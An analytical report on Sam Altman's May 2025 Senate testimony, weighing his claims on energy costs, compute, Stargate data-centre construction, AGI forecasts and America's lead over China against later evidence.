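# Sam Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony on energy, compute and beating China

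## The hearing of 8 May 2025 and what Altman told the senators

On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about what the country needed to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which by Altman's count then had more than 500 million weekly users. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, called the hearing. Three other executives testified: Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Altman argued for a great deal of building and very little regulation. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), contains a transcript of the session, which lasted just over three hours, and the witnesses' prepared statements and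 later written answers.

Much of the discussion was about compute, the computing power that AI models need, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training uses compute to make a model, by running enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and the compute it needs grows with the number of questions they ask. Companies now give the size of a large AI data centre as the electric power it draws, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. By Intrator's figures, at the end of 2024 CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) on about 360 megawatts, or 0.36 GW. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them.

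### The committee and the witnesses

Cruz set the direction of the hearing in advance. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he promised to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation, but not whether it would.

In his opening statement, Cruz argued that Washington had deliberately regulated the early internet lightly, while Europe regulated heavily. Congress deregulated with the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and two years later put a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. The American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. This is weaker evidence for light internet regulation than Cruz wanted, because he credited nearly all of the gap to technology and shale drilling together, and internet law had little to do with shale. He still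 favored a light approach, and said he would soon release a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI. In a sandbox, companies try out products while a regulator relaxes or waives some of the usual rules, normally for a limited time. Cruz also wanted his version to prevent "needless state overregulation."

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that the United States was in a race with China but disagreed about how to compete. She wanted the country to set technical standards and work with its allies. She called for a "tech NATO", in which the five most technologically sophisticated democracies would agree on rules and tell other countries whose equipment to trust. She objected to using export controls (limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad) as a bargaining chip in trade talks, and she thought President Trump's tariffs were making enemies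 of the countries she hoped to recruit. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, her side of the committee highlighted an exchange in which Su agreed that the country needed an export strategy and that allies, broadly defined, should get American technology under appropriate controls.

Standards were the only issue on which the witnesses visibly disagreed. Cantwell asked them to say yes or no to whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He was more supportive in his later written answers, suggesting that NIST could improve the methods for evaluating models, reconcile different countries' risk frameworks and help industry agree on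 technical standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. At the hearing, Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation.

All four witnesses worked for companies that stood to gain from what they recommended, and the companies did business with one another. Smith presented these ties as a strength. He showed a chart of the "AI stack", the layers from chips and data centres through models to applications, and said that Microsoft worked with all three of the other firms.

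AMD sells AI processors, so Su was also seeking customers when she asked for more computing capacity in America. She wanted simple export rules too, because foreign buyers who cannot get American chips will look elsewhere. She praised "open ecosystems", in which hardware and software from different makers work together. This is how AMD positions itself against Nvidia, whose approach Senator Gary Peters of Michigan described as closed, in contrast to hers.

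CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had gone public six weeks earlier. It had revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024 and a contract worth nearly $12 billion to supply OpenAI. It had contracted for 1.3 GW of power, more than three times what it was using. Intrator asked for faster permits and predictable rules across all the states, both of which CoreWeave needed for the construction it had ahead.

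Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion in its financial year on data centres and their equipment, over half of it in the United States. Its Copilot assistants were built on OpenAI's models. Smith complained that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine months for state and local permits. Microsoft was also building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and he wanted the government to drop the numerical caps that a Biden-era rule had placed on chip shipments to many friendly countries.

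Altman's interest was the largest relative to the size of his company. In January OpenAI had joined SoftBank and Oracle in announcing Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centres, and Altman conceded in a written answer to Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii that OpenAI was not yet profitable. It needed investors, permits, power and chips at once. In his opening remarks he also mentioned Helion, a fusion-power company he has backed, which gave him a second stake in federal support for new energy. He was fairly open about these interests, and admitted he was "talking my book a little bit" when he told Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri how much it mattered for American companies to win on products.

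The four witnesses came from one supply chain, so their agreement on nearly everything except NIST deserves less weight than it would from four unconnected witnesses. That doesn't make their testimony false, and Microsoft probably does know how long a wetlands permit takes. The panel had no electricity company, independent researcher or critic of the industry.

Few senators pressed the point. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, a very different reception from the one Altman had received two years before. She also noted how little he talked about safety. It was a small part of his testimony, but his prepared statement has a short paragraph on the risks of more capable systems, and he told Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado that outside testers were a critical part of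 OpenAI's process.

### Four claims, and where Altman made them

Altman made four claims that later events can test. Only one of them is in the statement he submitted beforehand.

"Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," Altman wrote. At the hearing, he called for data centres, permits for electricity, and American factories for chips, network equipment and server racks.

Altman made the claim about energy in reply to Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, who had asked how federal policy could encourage AI development at home. Altman answered that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy", and that he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. He did not make that argument in his prepared statement, where he mentioned energy twice, once as a field of research in which the national laboratories use OpenAI's models and once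 in a list of what AI needs, along with chips, training data and supercomputers.

The other two came in answer to questions from Cruz. He asked all four witnesses whether America or China was winning, and by how much. Altman said he thought American models were the best in the world but put the lead at "not a huge amount of time". He doesn't estimate the lead or name China in his prepared statement, though he writes that American-led AI must defeat an "authoritarian" version. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style "heavy handed prior approval" process, in which developers need the government's permission first. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. His prepared statement doesn't discuss prior approval, so the best-known word of his testimony was an unscripted reply to Cruz's description of the policy.

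### The prepared statement and its dated forecasts

Altman told the committee that his written statement covered the basics. Instead of reading it aloud, he talked about growing up in St. Louis, where he had stayed up at night in an attic learning to program. The dated forecasts therefore appear only in the written statement, and no senator asked him about the boldest of them during the session.

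In Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, the forecasts follow from three "scaling principles". One is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Another is that computers overtake people on new tests ever sooner: the typical wait was once 20 years from a test's introduction, then five, and is now one or two. The remaining principle is the most interesting, because it contains an economic argument in two steps. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Write *I* for intelligence and *R* for resources, and this is

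*I* ≈ log *R*.

With logarithms to base ten, each further unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before, which alone would discourage an investor. But Altman also claims that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as *I* rises. If the growth were only exponential, value would rise as a fixed power of *R* and might not repay the investment. With faster growth, value eventually exceeds any fixed power of *R*, so a big enough investment always pays off.

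Researchers have a good deal of evidence for scaling laws of the first kind, but they measure a model's error rather than its "intelligence", for which Altman offers no unit. Spending at the scale of Stargate depends on the second step, which Altman begins with "We believe" and supports with no data.

Altman's boldest forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2016 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had testified at an earlier Cruz hearing that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. Altman now wrote that OpenAI was "confident" of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. That deadline is still more than two years off, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), the company declared in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", and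 Brockman, by then its president, called the model a "generational leap". The announcement came about ten years after Brockman's 2016 testimony, at the early end of his range.

It is harder to say whether the forecast has come true, because its wording is vague. Altman himself called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He did not list the fields or propose a test, and "increasingly complex" has no upper limit. An "era" can also begin before the thing it is named after. OpenAI may already have met a generous reading of the definition. A strict reading would require the system to match people at most of the work they do, and a company's announcement about its own product is not enough to establish that.

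Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman said that he was excited and felt small next to it, and that people had to approach it with "humility and some caution". He gave no date. By December 2026 he was saying on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Sanders adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, so the remark indicates Altman's confidence more than it offers a second forecast that can be scored.

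For 2025, Altman promised tools for "sophisticated software engineering" and agents for real-world tasks such as making doctor's appointments or helping to run a business. This was the safest of his predictions, since OpenAI controlled its own release schedule, and it proved correct. The company released its coding agent Codex later that May and ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, in July. Altman also predicted that these agents would be "super assistants" working with people in every industry, doctors in all specialties and scientists in every field, but he did not specify how widely used or reliable they would have to be for that to count as true.

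There is some evidence that he has tended to expect such effects too early. At the hearing he told Peters that AI differed from earlier technologies in the potential speed of the change in jobs, which "could be pretty fast". By August 2026 he had conceded that he was wrong about an earlier prediction of this kind. In *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he recalls thinking that disruption would come very quickly once GPT-4 arrived in 2023, and says that it did not. He attributed the delay to the inertia of the economy rather than to the technology, and welcomed it because it would make the transition gentler. He was talking about GPT-4, not the agents of 2025, but the same inertia slows the move from releasing an agent to having one in every doctor's office.

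The wording is softer for 2026, when AI "may" unlock a wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments on climate, health and national security. Because of the "may", no outcome could prove this wrong. Read as a firm prediction, it would require a breakthrough in one of those three fields from an experiment that an AI system designed, so a mathematical proof would not count, however important. Altman's spoken claim was grander and had no date. He told Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois that AI would "at some point" deliver a decade of scientific progress in a year. In Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), published on 2 December, he says that OpenAI's next class of models will be able to help discover new science, but this is another promise and not evidence for the earlier one.

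The last forecast is for 2027, when AI-powered robotics "could" extend the productivity gains into the physical world and take over routine tasks. That year has not begun, and "could" makes this forecast as hard to disprove as "may" makes the one before it. Altman's more recent comments about the physical world are even vaguer. On the December podcast that Sanders reports, he spoke of nanobots and a space elevator, and wondered about future models' abilities, "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else".

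## Energy, data centres and the cost of AI

In a brief answer to Senator Budd, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Altman said robots would eventually make chips and network gear so efficiently that the equipment would keep getting cheaper. Energy is different, he argued, because "an electron is an electron". As the equipment got cheaper, the cost of AI would therefore converge to the cost of the electricity that runs it. He added that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy".

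Altman's statement about energy makes two claims, one about cost and one about quantity. The cost claim is much weaker, because electricity is still a small part of what AI costs.

### What a gigawatt costs

Data-centre computers that draw 1 GW around the clock use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money going into AI, puts the average industrial electricity price in the states where American data centres cluster at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity costs about $730 million a year.

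The equipment costs far more. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI gives $44 billion as the typical capital cost of a gigawatt of servers, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, such as the building, electrical equipment, labour and land. To compare this with a yearly electricity bill, Epoch AI's cost model uses a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the purchase price that an owner must earn back each year to repay the investment with a return before the equipment wears out. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Applying it to the whole $14 billion (land needs slightly different treatment, but is a small item) gives

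0.24 × $30 billion = $7.2 billion a year for hardware

0.13 × $14 billion = $1.8 billion a year for the rest.

With electricity, the total is about $9.75 billion, and energy's share is 7.5 percent.

That sum leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes, and assumes that the machines never idle. Epoch AI includes those costs in a fuller model, assumes that the computers run at 71 percent of capacity, and adds 14 percent to their power use for cooling and other overheads. It estimates a total of $8.5 billion a year, of which energy is about 7 percent. Energy remains a small share even at a higher electricity price. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, puts a gigawatt site's spending on power at $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the same capital charges, that is about an eighth of the total.

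For energy to make up half the total cost, the yearly charge for hardware and buildings would have to fall from $9 billion to $730 million, a factor of about 12. Cheaper chips alone would not be enough. Even if the servers were free, the building and its equipment would still cost $1.8 billion a year, and energy would be less than 30 percent of the total. For Altman's claim to hold, robots would therefore have to build the data centres as well as make the chips. His next version of the claim, in the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, included robotic construction: the cost of intelligence converges to "near" the cost of electricity as the production of whole data centres becomes automatic.

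Longer-lasting chips would also help Altman, because Epoch AI's yearly total falls from about $13 billion to $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years instead of three.

### Cheaper power stations and better chips

But power stations are equipment too. Turbines and solar panels are made in factories, and a robot that can build a chip plant can presumably build a gas plant. Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026) puts the cost of the largest gas plant planned in America, a 9.2 GW plant at Piketon, Ohio, at $33 billion, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure for a data centre is roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, counting the power of the whole facility and not just its servers. Robots could lower both costs.

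They could not make the gas, the land or the permission to build. If those stay scarce, energy may well get cheaper more slowly than chips do, as the convergence claim requires. But Altman didn't argue this at the hearing, and it fits poorly with his hopes for cheap energy. According to Fortune (2025), he said in July 2025 that the industry looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase adapts a promise that the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission made in 1954 about electricity, which power companies still meter. If AI ends up costing what energy costs, it can be too cheap to meter only if energy is as well.

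The line about electrons also doesn't account for how much AI a given amount of electricity can produce. Su told the senators that chips had become about 30 times more energy-efficient over the last few years. In a written answer to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, OpenAI described distillation, in which developers use a large model to produce a smaller one that needs less power for particular tasks. Even if the cost of AI did converge to the cost of energy, the price of AI could keep falling while electricity prices stayed the same.

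In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (2025), published a week after the hearing, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental footprint, linked Altman's remark to Silicon Valley's pursuit of AGI through ever bigger systems. On this view, the demand for electricity results from how a few companies have chosen to build AI, and her full title names concentration of power as the problem to fix. She has a point, because the energy used to produce an answer depends partly on how the system is designed. It is less clear that better design would reduce total energy use. Altman wrote in his prepared statement that lower prices "lead to much more use", and OpenAI has kept seeking gigawatts of power even as its models have become more efficient.

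Altman's claim about quantity still holds, because a shortage of electricity can delay a data centre even when electricity is a small part of its cost. In the worked example, doubling the price of electricity would add only 7.5 percent to the yearly total, while hardware and buildings sitting idle for lack of power would cost about $25 million a day. An owner in that position would pay a very high price to be connected. Speaking from experience, Intrator told Budd that the existing grid had some spare capacity, but that once data centres had used it up, the question would be how to get new power online at all.

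In his prepared statement, Smith said the tightest limit was perhaps a shortage of skilled workers, such as electricians and pipefitters, rather than energy. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over a decade.

### The tenfold fall in prices

In his prepared statement, Altman supports his claim that the price of AI falls tenfold every year with a single example. He wrote that the price per token (a chunk of text, typically a little shorter than a word) dropped "about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

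OpenAI's list prices don't support Altman's figure of a 150-fold price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 started at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output. GPT-4o started in May 2024 at $5 and $15, a sixth of GPT-4's input price and a quarter of its output price. A cut that August brought GPT-4o to $2.50 and $10, a twelfth and a sixth of GPT-4's prices. The figure is closer to the drop for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version that OpenAI released in July 2024 at 15 cents and 60 cents. GPT-4 had cost 200 times as much for input and 100 times as much for output. The midpoint is 150, which may be where Altman's figure came from.

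If prices fell tenfold a year, they would have dropped about 15-fold in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The drop to GPT-4o was much smaller and the drop to GPT-4o mini much larger, so the example is a poor guide to the rate. The trend is real, though, and Altman may have understated it. In March 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the price of matching a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The price of the best model on sale has fallen much more slowly. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 at $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, the same output price as GPT-4o a year earlier.

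These price falls pose a problem for the convergence claim. If electricity is 7.5 percent of the cost, the price of an answer can fall about 13-fold before it covers only the electricity. At Altman's rate, that takes under fourteen months. Prices had already been falling for longer than that when he testified, so unless OpenAI was selling at an enormous loss, the electricity used for each answer must have been falling too.

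### What OpenAI has built

Altman told Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska that he did not think anything else would help if the country got infrastructure wrong. The day before, he had visited the first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which he called "what will be the largest AI training facility in the world".

The Abilene data centre is running, but by mid-2026 it was not the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI put its computers at 824 megawatts, compared with 1,246 at Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis and 1,037 at a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Abilene is part of Stargate, but its construction was well under way before OpenAI and its partners announced the programme in January 2025. OpenAI later pulled out of a planned expansion there.

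He also told Markey that OpenAI had proposed, or was in the process of building, "a 10-gigawatt facility". Markey cut him off before he could say where. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-centre and power projects, gives 10 GW as the goal for Stargate as a whole, spread over several states. Abilene's 824 megawatts are about 8 percent of that goal.

Most of the rest is still planned or under construction. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI called Stargate Frontier, and construction was well advanced in October 2026. In southern New Mexico, Oracle will lease a campus for 18 years, and OpenAI will eventually use it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will have 1,750 megawatts of computers by the end of 2028, at a capital cost of $66.3 billion. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, not far below the figure in the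 worked example. In satellite images from 22 June 2026, Epoch AI found earthworks, a large solar array and main buildings going up, but no working computers.

The project at Piketon, Ohio, is the closest match to the single giant site that Altman mentioned. President Trump announced its 9.2 GW gas plant in February 2026, with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy as the operator. By June OpenAI was in talks to lease a data centre there. With the plant still only planned and the lease under negotiation, the project is far from providing a gigawatt of working capacity. Such announcements are common. According to a Cleanview headline from October 2026, data-centre developers had announced more than 100 GW of power plants for their own use.

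Epoch AI reviewed seven American Stargate sites and concluded that the $500 billion programme was "more than pure ambition". Work had begun across the country, early enough to finish by 2029, but Epoch expected trouble with financing and with buying equipment on such a scale.

The American chip factories that Altman wanted would take longer to build than data centres. Su, whose company was among the first customers of the new Arizona factory of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, wrote to Cantwell after the hearing that building leading-edge manufacturing would be "a years-long project" and that it was not viable to put all of it in one location.

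### Gas now, clean energy later

Altman was blunter about where the power would come from at the hearing than in a later written answer. At the hearing, he told Senator John Curtis of Utah that cheaper energy in the short term "probably looks like more natural gas", with solar useful for some purposes and advanced nuclear power to follow. When Senator Schatz asked in writing about clean energy, Altman said that OpenAI expected its near-term projects to have "significant clean energy components", including nuclear, solar, wind and large batteries.

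The spoken answer has turned out to be the better guide. The Abilene campus has its own 360-megawatt gas plant, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Shackelford County campus will have far more gas power. On 19 November 2026 the power company VoltaGrid received a permit to install 620 gas engines there, with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. An earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs, so it needs more than 1,400 megawatts. The new engines may be able to supply all of it.

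The plan for the New Mexico site is to run it off the grid on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Fuel cells normally turn natural gas into electricity without burning it, which pollutes the local air less but still releases carbon dioxide. The solar array in the satellite pictures is a clean source of power and may be a significant one, depending on its size. Altman's written answer set no percentage, so OpenAI could defend it with a fairly small amount of solar power, but a senator who read it would be unlikely to have expected 620 gas engines.

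### Electricity bills and local opposition

Curtis also asked how to put "a little bit of a firewall" between data centres and the households that share the grid with them. Altman answered that the best protection was to generate much more electricity. He said that if the government made it easy to build power plants at a reasonable profit, the market would supply them, and rates would hold steady or even fall.

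The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that household electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in the year to December 2025, against 2.7 percent for consumer prices overall. Ageing wires and more expensive gas account for part of that. The effect of data centres is easier to see in the auctions through which PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states including Ohio and Pennsylvania, pays power stations to be available. The auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in 2024, then to $329 in July 2025. PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

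None of this refutes Altman, whose answer was conditional on new supply that has mostly not arrived, but he did not say who would pay in the meantime. Smith was more specific, saying that Microsoft had asked Wisconsin's utility commission to charge it a higher rate so that its neighbours would not have to pay for grid improvements. In its written answer to Markey, OpenAI said only that it would work with utilities and regulators so that its costs did not "unfairly burden" local customers. Its private gas plants may protect those customers more effectively, since a campus that makes its own electricity takes none from the grid, though it still competes with other power stations for gas.

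People living near data centres object to more than their bills. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and a Stargate site in Michigan has met local opposition. Floodlight reports that developers in Texas combine nondisclosure agreements with minor air permits, the kind dry cleaners commonly use, so residents may first learn of a plant when its exhaust stacks go up.

Texas matters most here because Altman had held it up to Curtis as the state for others to study, saying it "really has been unbelievable" at moving quickly. In September 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to pause every permit related to data centres. Six weeks later he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, reported in mid-November that the regulator had resumed approving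 permits while Abbott was still in office. Within days it approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants, including the one for OpenAI. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has said that she can't stop data centres that already hold permits, so developers have a strong reason to get theirs before then.

To build, OpenAI needs money as well as permits. It still needed outside money in 2025, so financing may matter more than the price of power. One extra percentage point of interest on the $44 billion in the worked example costs $440 million in the first year, equal to 60 percent of the electricity bill.

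## The race with China

The four witnesses agreed that America was ahead of China in AI, but each judged the race by a different part of the industry. Altman thought America's lead in models was real but short. Su said America also led in chips, but warned that China was catching up because "there are multiple ways to do things". Intrator called building and powering very large sites America's "Achilles heel". Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He said that 18 percent of the world's people live in China and 4 percent in the United States, which leaves 78 percent for the two countries to compete over.

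Altman's strategy for winning was close to Smith's. He told Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey that "we want the whole world on the U.S. stack", from chips to ChatGPT. He told Schmitt that other countries would make great chips and train great models, but that a product people use every day is harder to match, because its maker can keep improving it based on how people use it. On this theory, a short lead in models is enough for America as long as people keep choosing American products.

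### How far behind the Chinese models are

Two senators estimated the American lead, and Altman neither disputed their figures nor gave his own. Schmitt suggested that Chinese language models were perhaps two to six months behind, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said about six months.

Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and closed models, which people can use only through the makers' services. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between the countries. It leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better than the open ones, and anything that laboratories in either country have not released.

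*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier.

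Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It has since reached 93 because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the race looks closest just after a Chinese release. Gaps that are similar in days can also differ in points. Kimi is 31 points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and only 14 points above Ergo, although the gaps in days are 93 and 84.

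Other tests give longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of that index. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

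The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the difference suggests that this raises open models' scores more than closed models'. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's figures, however, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, further than Meta's Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind in 2024.

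Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR. It finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the closed leader can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. For open models the doubling time is only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They may well not continue, since a follower has fewer known methods left to adopt as it gets closer.

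All these estimates fit Altman's "not a huge amount of time", but so would almost any lead under a year. His remark to Schmitt that winning on products had "a very strong compounding effect" can be tested more strictly. If that effect were strong enough to carry over to models, the lead should have grown in the nineteen months since he spoke. It has not clearly grown, and on Raschka's measure it is shorter than when R1 came out.

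### DeepSeek and how China keeps up

Cruz asked each witness how big a deal DeepSeek was. Altman, whose company was DeepSeek's most obvious competitor, said it was "not a huge deal." He said DeepSeek had made a good open model and an app that briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads, and that he expected more great models to come. Su and Smith put its importance somewhere in the middle. Intrator called it "a starting gun" for a public that had not realised China was a serious competitor.

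Altman was probably right about R1 but too relaxed about what it represented. The newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's success to speed, because DeepSeek moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, sooner than many American companies did. A company can lose that kind of advantage quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came from steady work on data, algorithms and scale, which makes for a rival that is harder to outpace. Interconnects estimates that K3 cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

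Chinese developers have kept up with far less compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A sevenfold advantage sounds as if it should buy a long lead, but Altman's own scaling principles suggest otherwise. If the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, a country with 1/7.2 of the compute reaches that level after

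log₁₀ 7.2 ≈ 0.86 years,

or about ten months. The sum is crude, because Altman's rule concerns the price of using a model rather than training one, and no company has a whole country's chips. Still, ten months is longer than most of the measured lags, so Chinese developers seem to be doing better than their share of the chips would predict.

Su said that constraints push people towards other methods. Smith agreed and added that DeepSeek had hired almost all of its 200 or so employees within four years of their leaving university, so that they would not bring traditional ways of working.

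A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party offers a less flattering explanation. Their November 2026 report, by two Republican chairmen, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Both explanations could be true, but copying can only help a developer stay close to the leader, and can't by itself put it ahead. Limits on chip exports also do little to stop copying, because a developer can collect a model's answers without owning the chips that produced them.

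### Chips, power and the diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of GPUs that second-tier countries could buy. That tier included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Smith said that by imposing the caps, the United States had told 120 nations they could not necessarily rely on it for AI. Cruz and Cantwell had both opposed the rule, and by the time of the hearing President Trump had confirmed he planned to rescind it.

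Cruz asked what should replace it. He mentioned that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, thought American chips should go everywhere, even to China. None of the witnesses endorsed that, and all accepted some restrictions. Smith, who had the most specific plan, would let trusted operators put even the most advanced GPUs in foreign data centres if the sites met security standards and had safeguards to stop the chips from being diverted or used by the Chinese military.

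Altman said the aim should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". OpenAI would train its models in the United States and build data centres for inference with partners abroad. His prepared statement describes a programme called OpenAI for Countries, in which OpenAI helps a country build data centres and the country invests in Stargate. He did not tell Cruz how many chips, if any, China should be able to buy, which is a central question in export policy. His prepared statement also weakens his distinction between training and inference, because it says that more compute at the inference stage makes a model more intelligent too.

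Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits its access to American technology. Even so, according to the House report, NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This result doesn't prove that the controls are useless, because Zhipu might have done even better without them.

The witnesses worried more about competing with China on power than on any other input to AI. When Senator Sullivan suggested that energy was an American advantage, Smith replied that China could build power plants "maybe more and faster than any other country". This is awkward for Altman, because if energy eventually limits how much AI a country can have, as he told Budd, the country that builds power plants fastest has the better long-term position.

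For now, China's shortage of chips matters more than its supply of electricity, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and extra power can't train models without chips. American companies have the chips but struggle to connect them to power. Export controls can therefore protect the American lead until China can make enough good chips, and faster permitting in the United States would be a way to use that time.

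The senators disagreed about what kinds of power plants to build. Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained that wind and solar had made up 90 percent of the country's new generation in 2024. Markey cited 94 percent, counting batteries, as a reason to keep the subsidies that Trump wanted to end. If either figure is right, a sharp fall in wind and solar construction would leave a large shortfall in new generation until enough gas or nuclear plants could make up for it.

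### Chinese models in American companies

Altman told Cruz that it would be bad if DeepSeek's app looked likely to beat ChatGPT and other American apps as the default AI system, but that this wasn't happening. Chinese models have since spread in America through business use, which app rankings don't measure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so this use doesn't appear in sales figures either.

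Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the House chairmen give much the same explanation for why American companies use Chinese models, even though they want those companies to stop relying on them.

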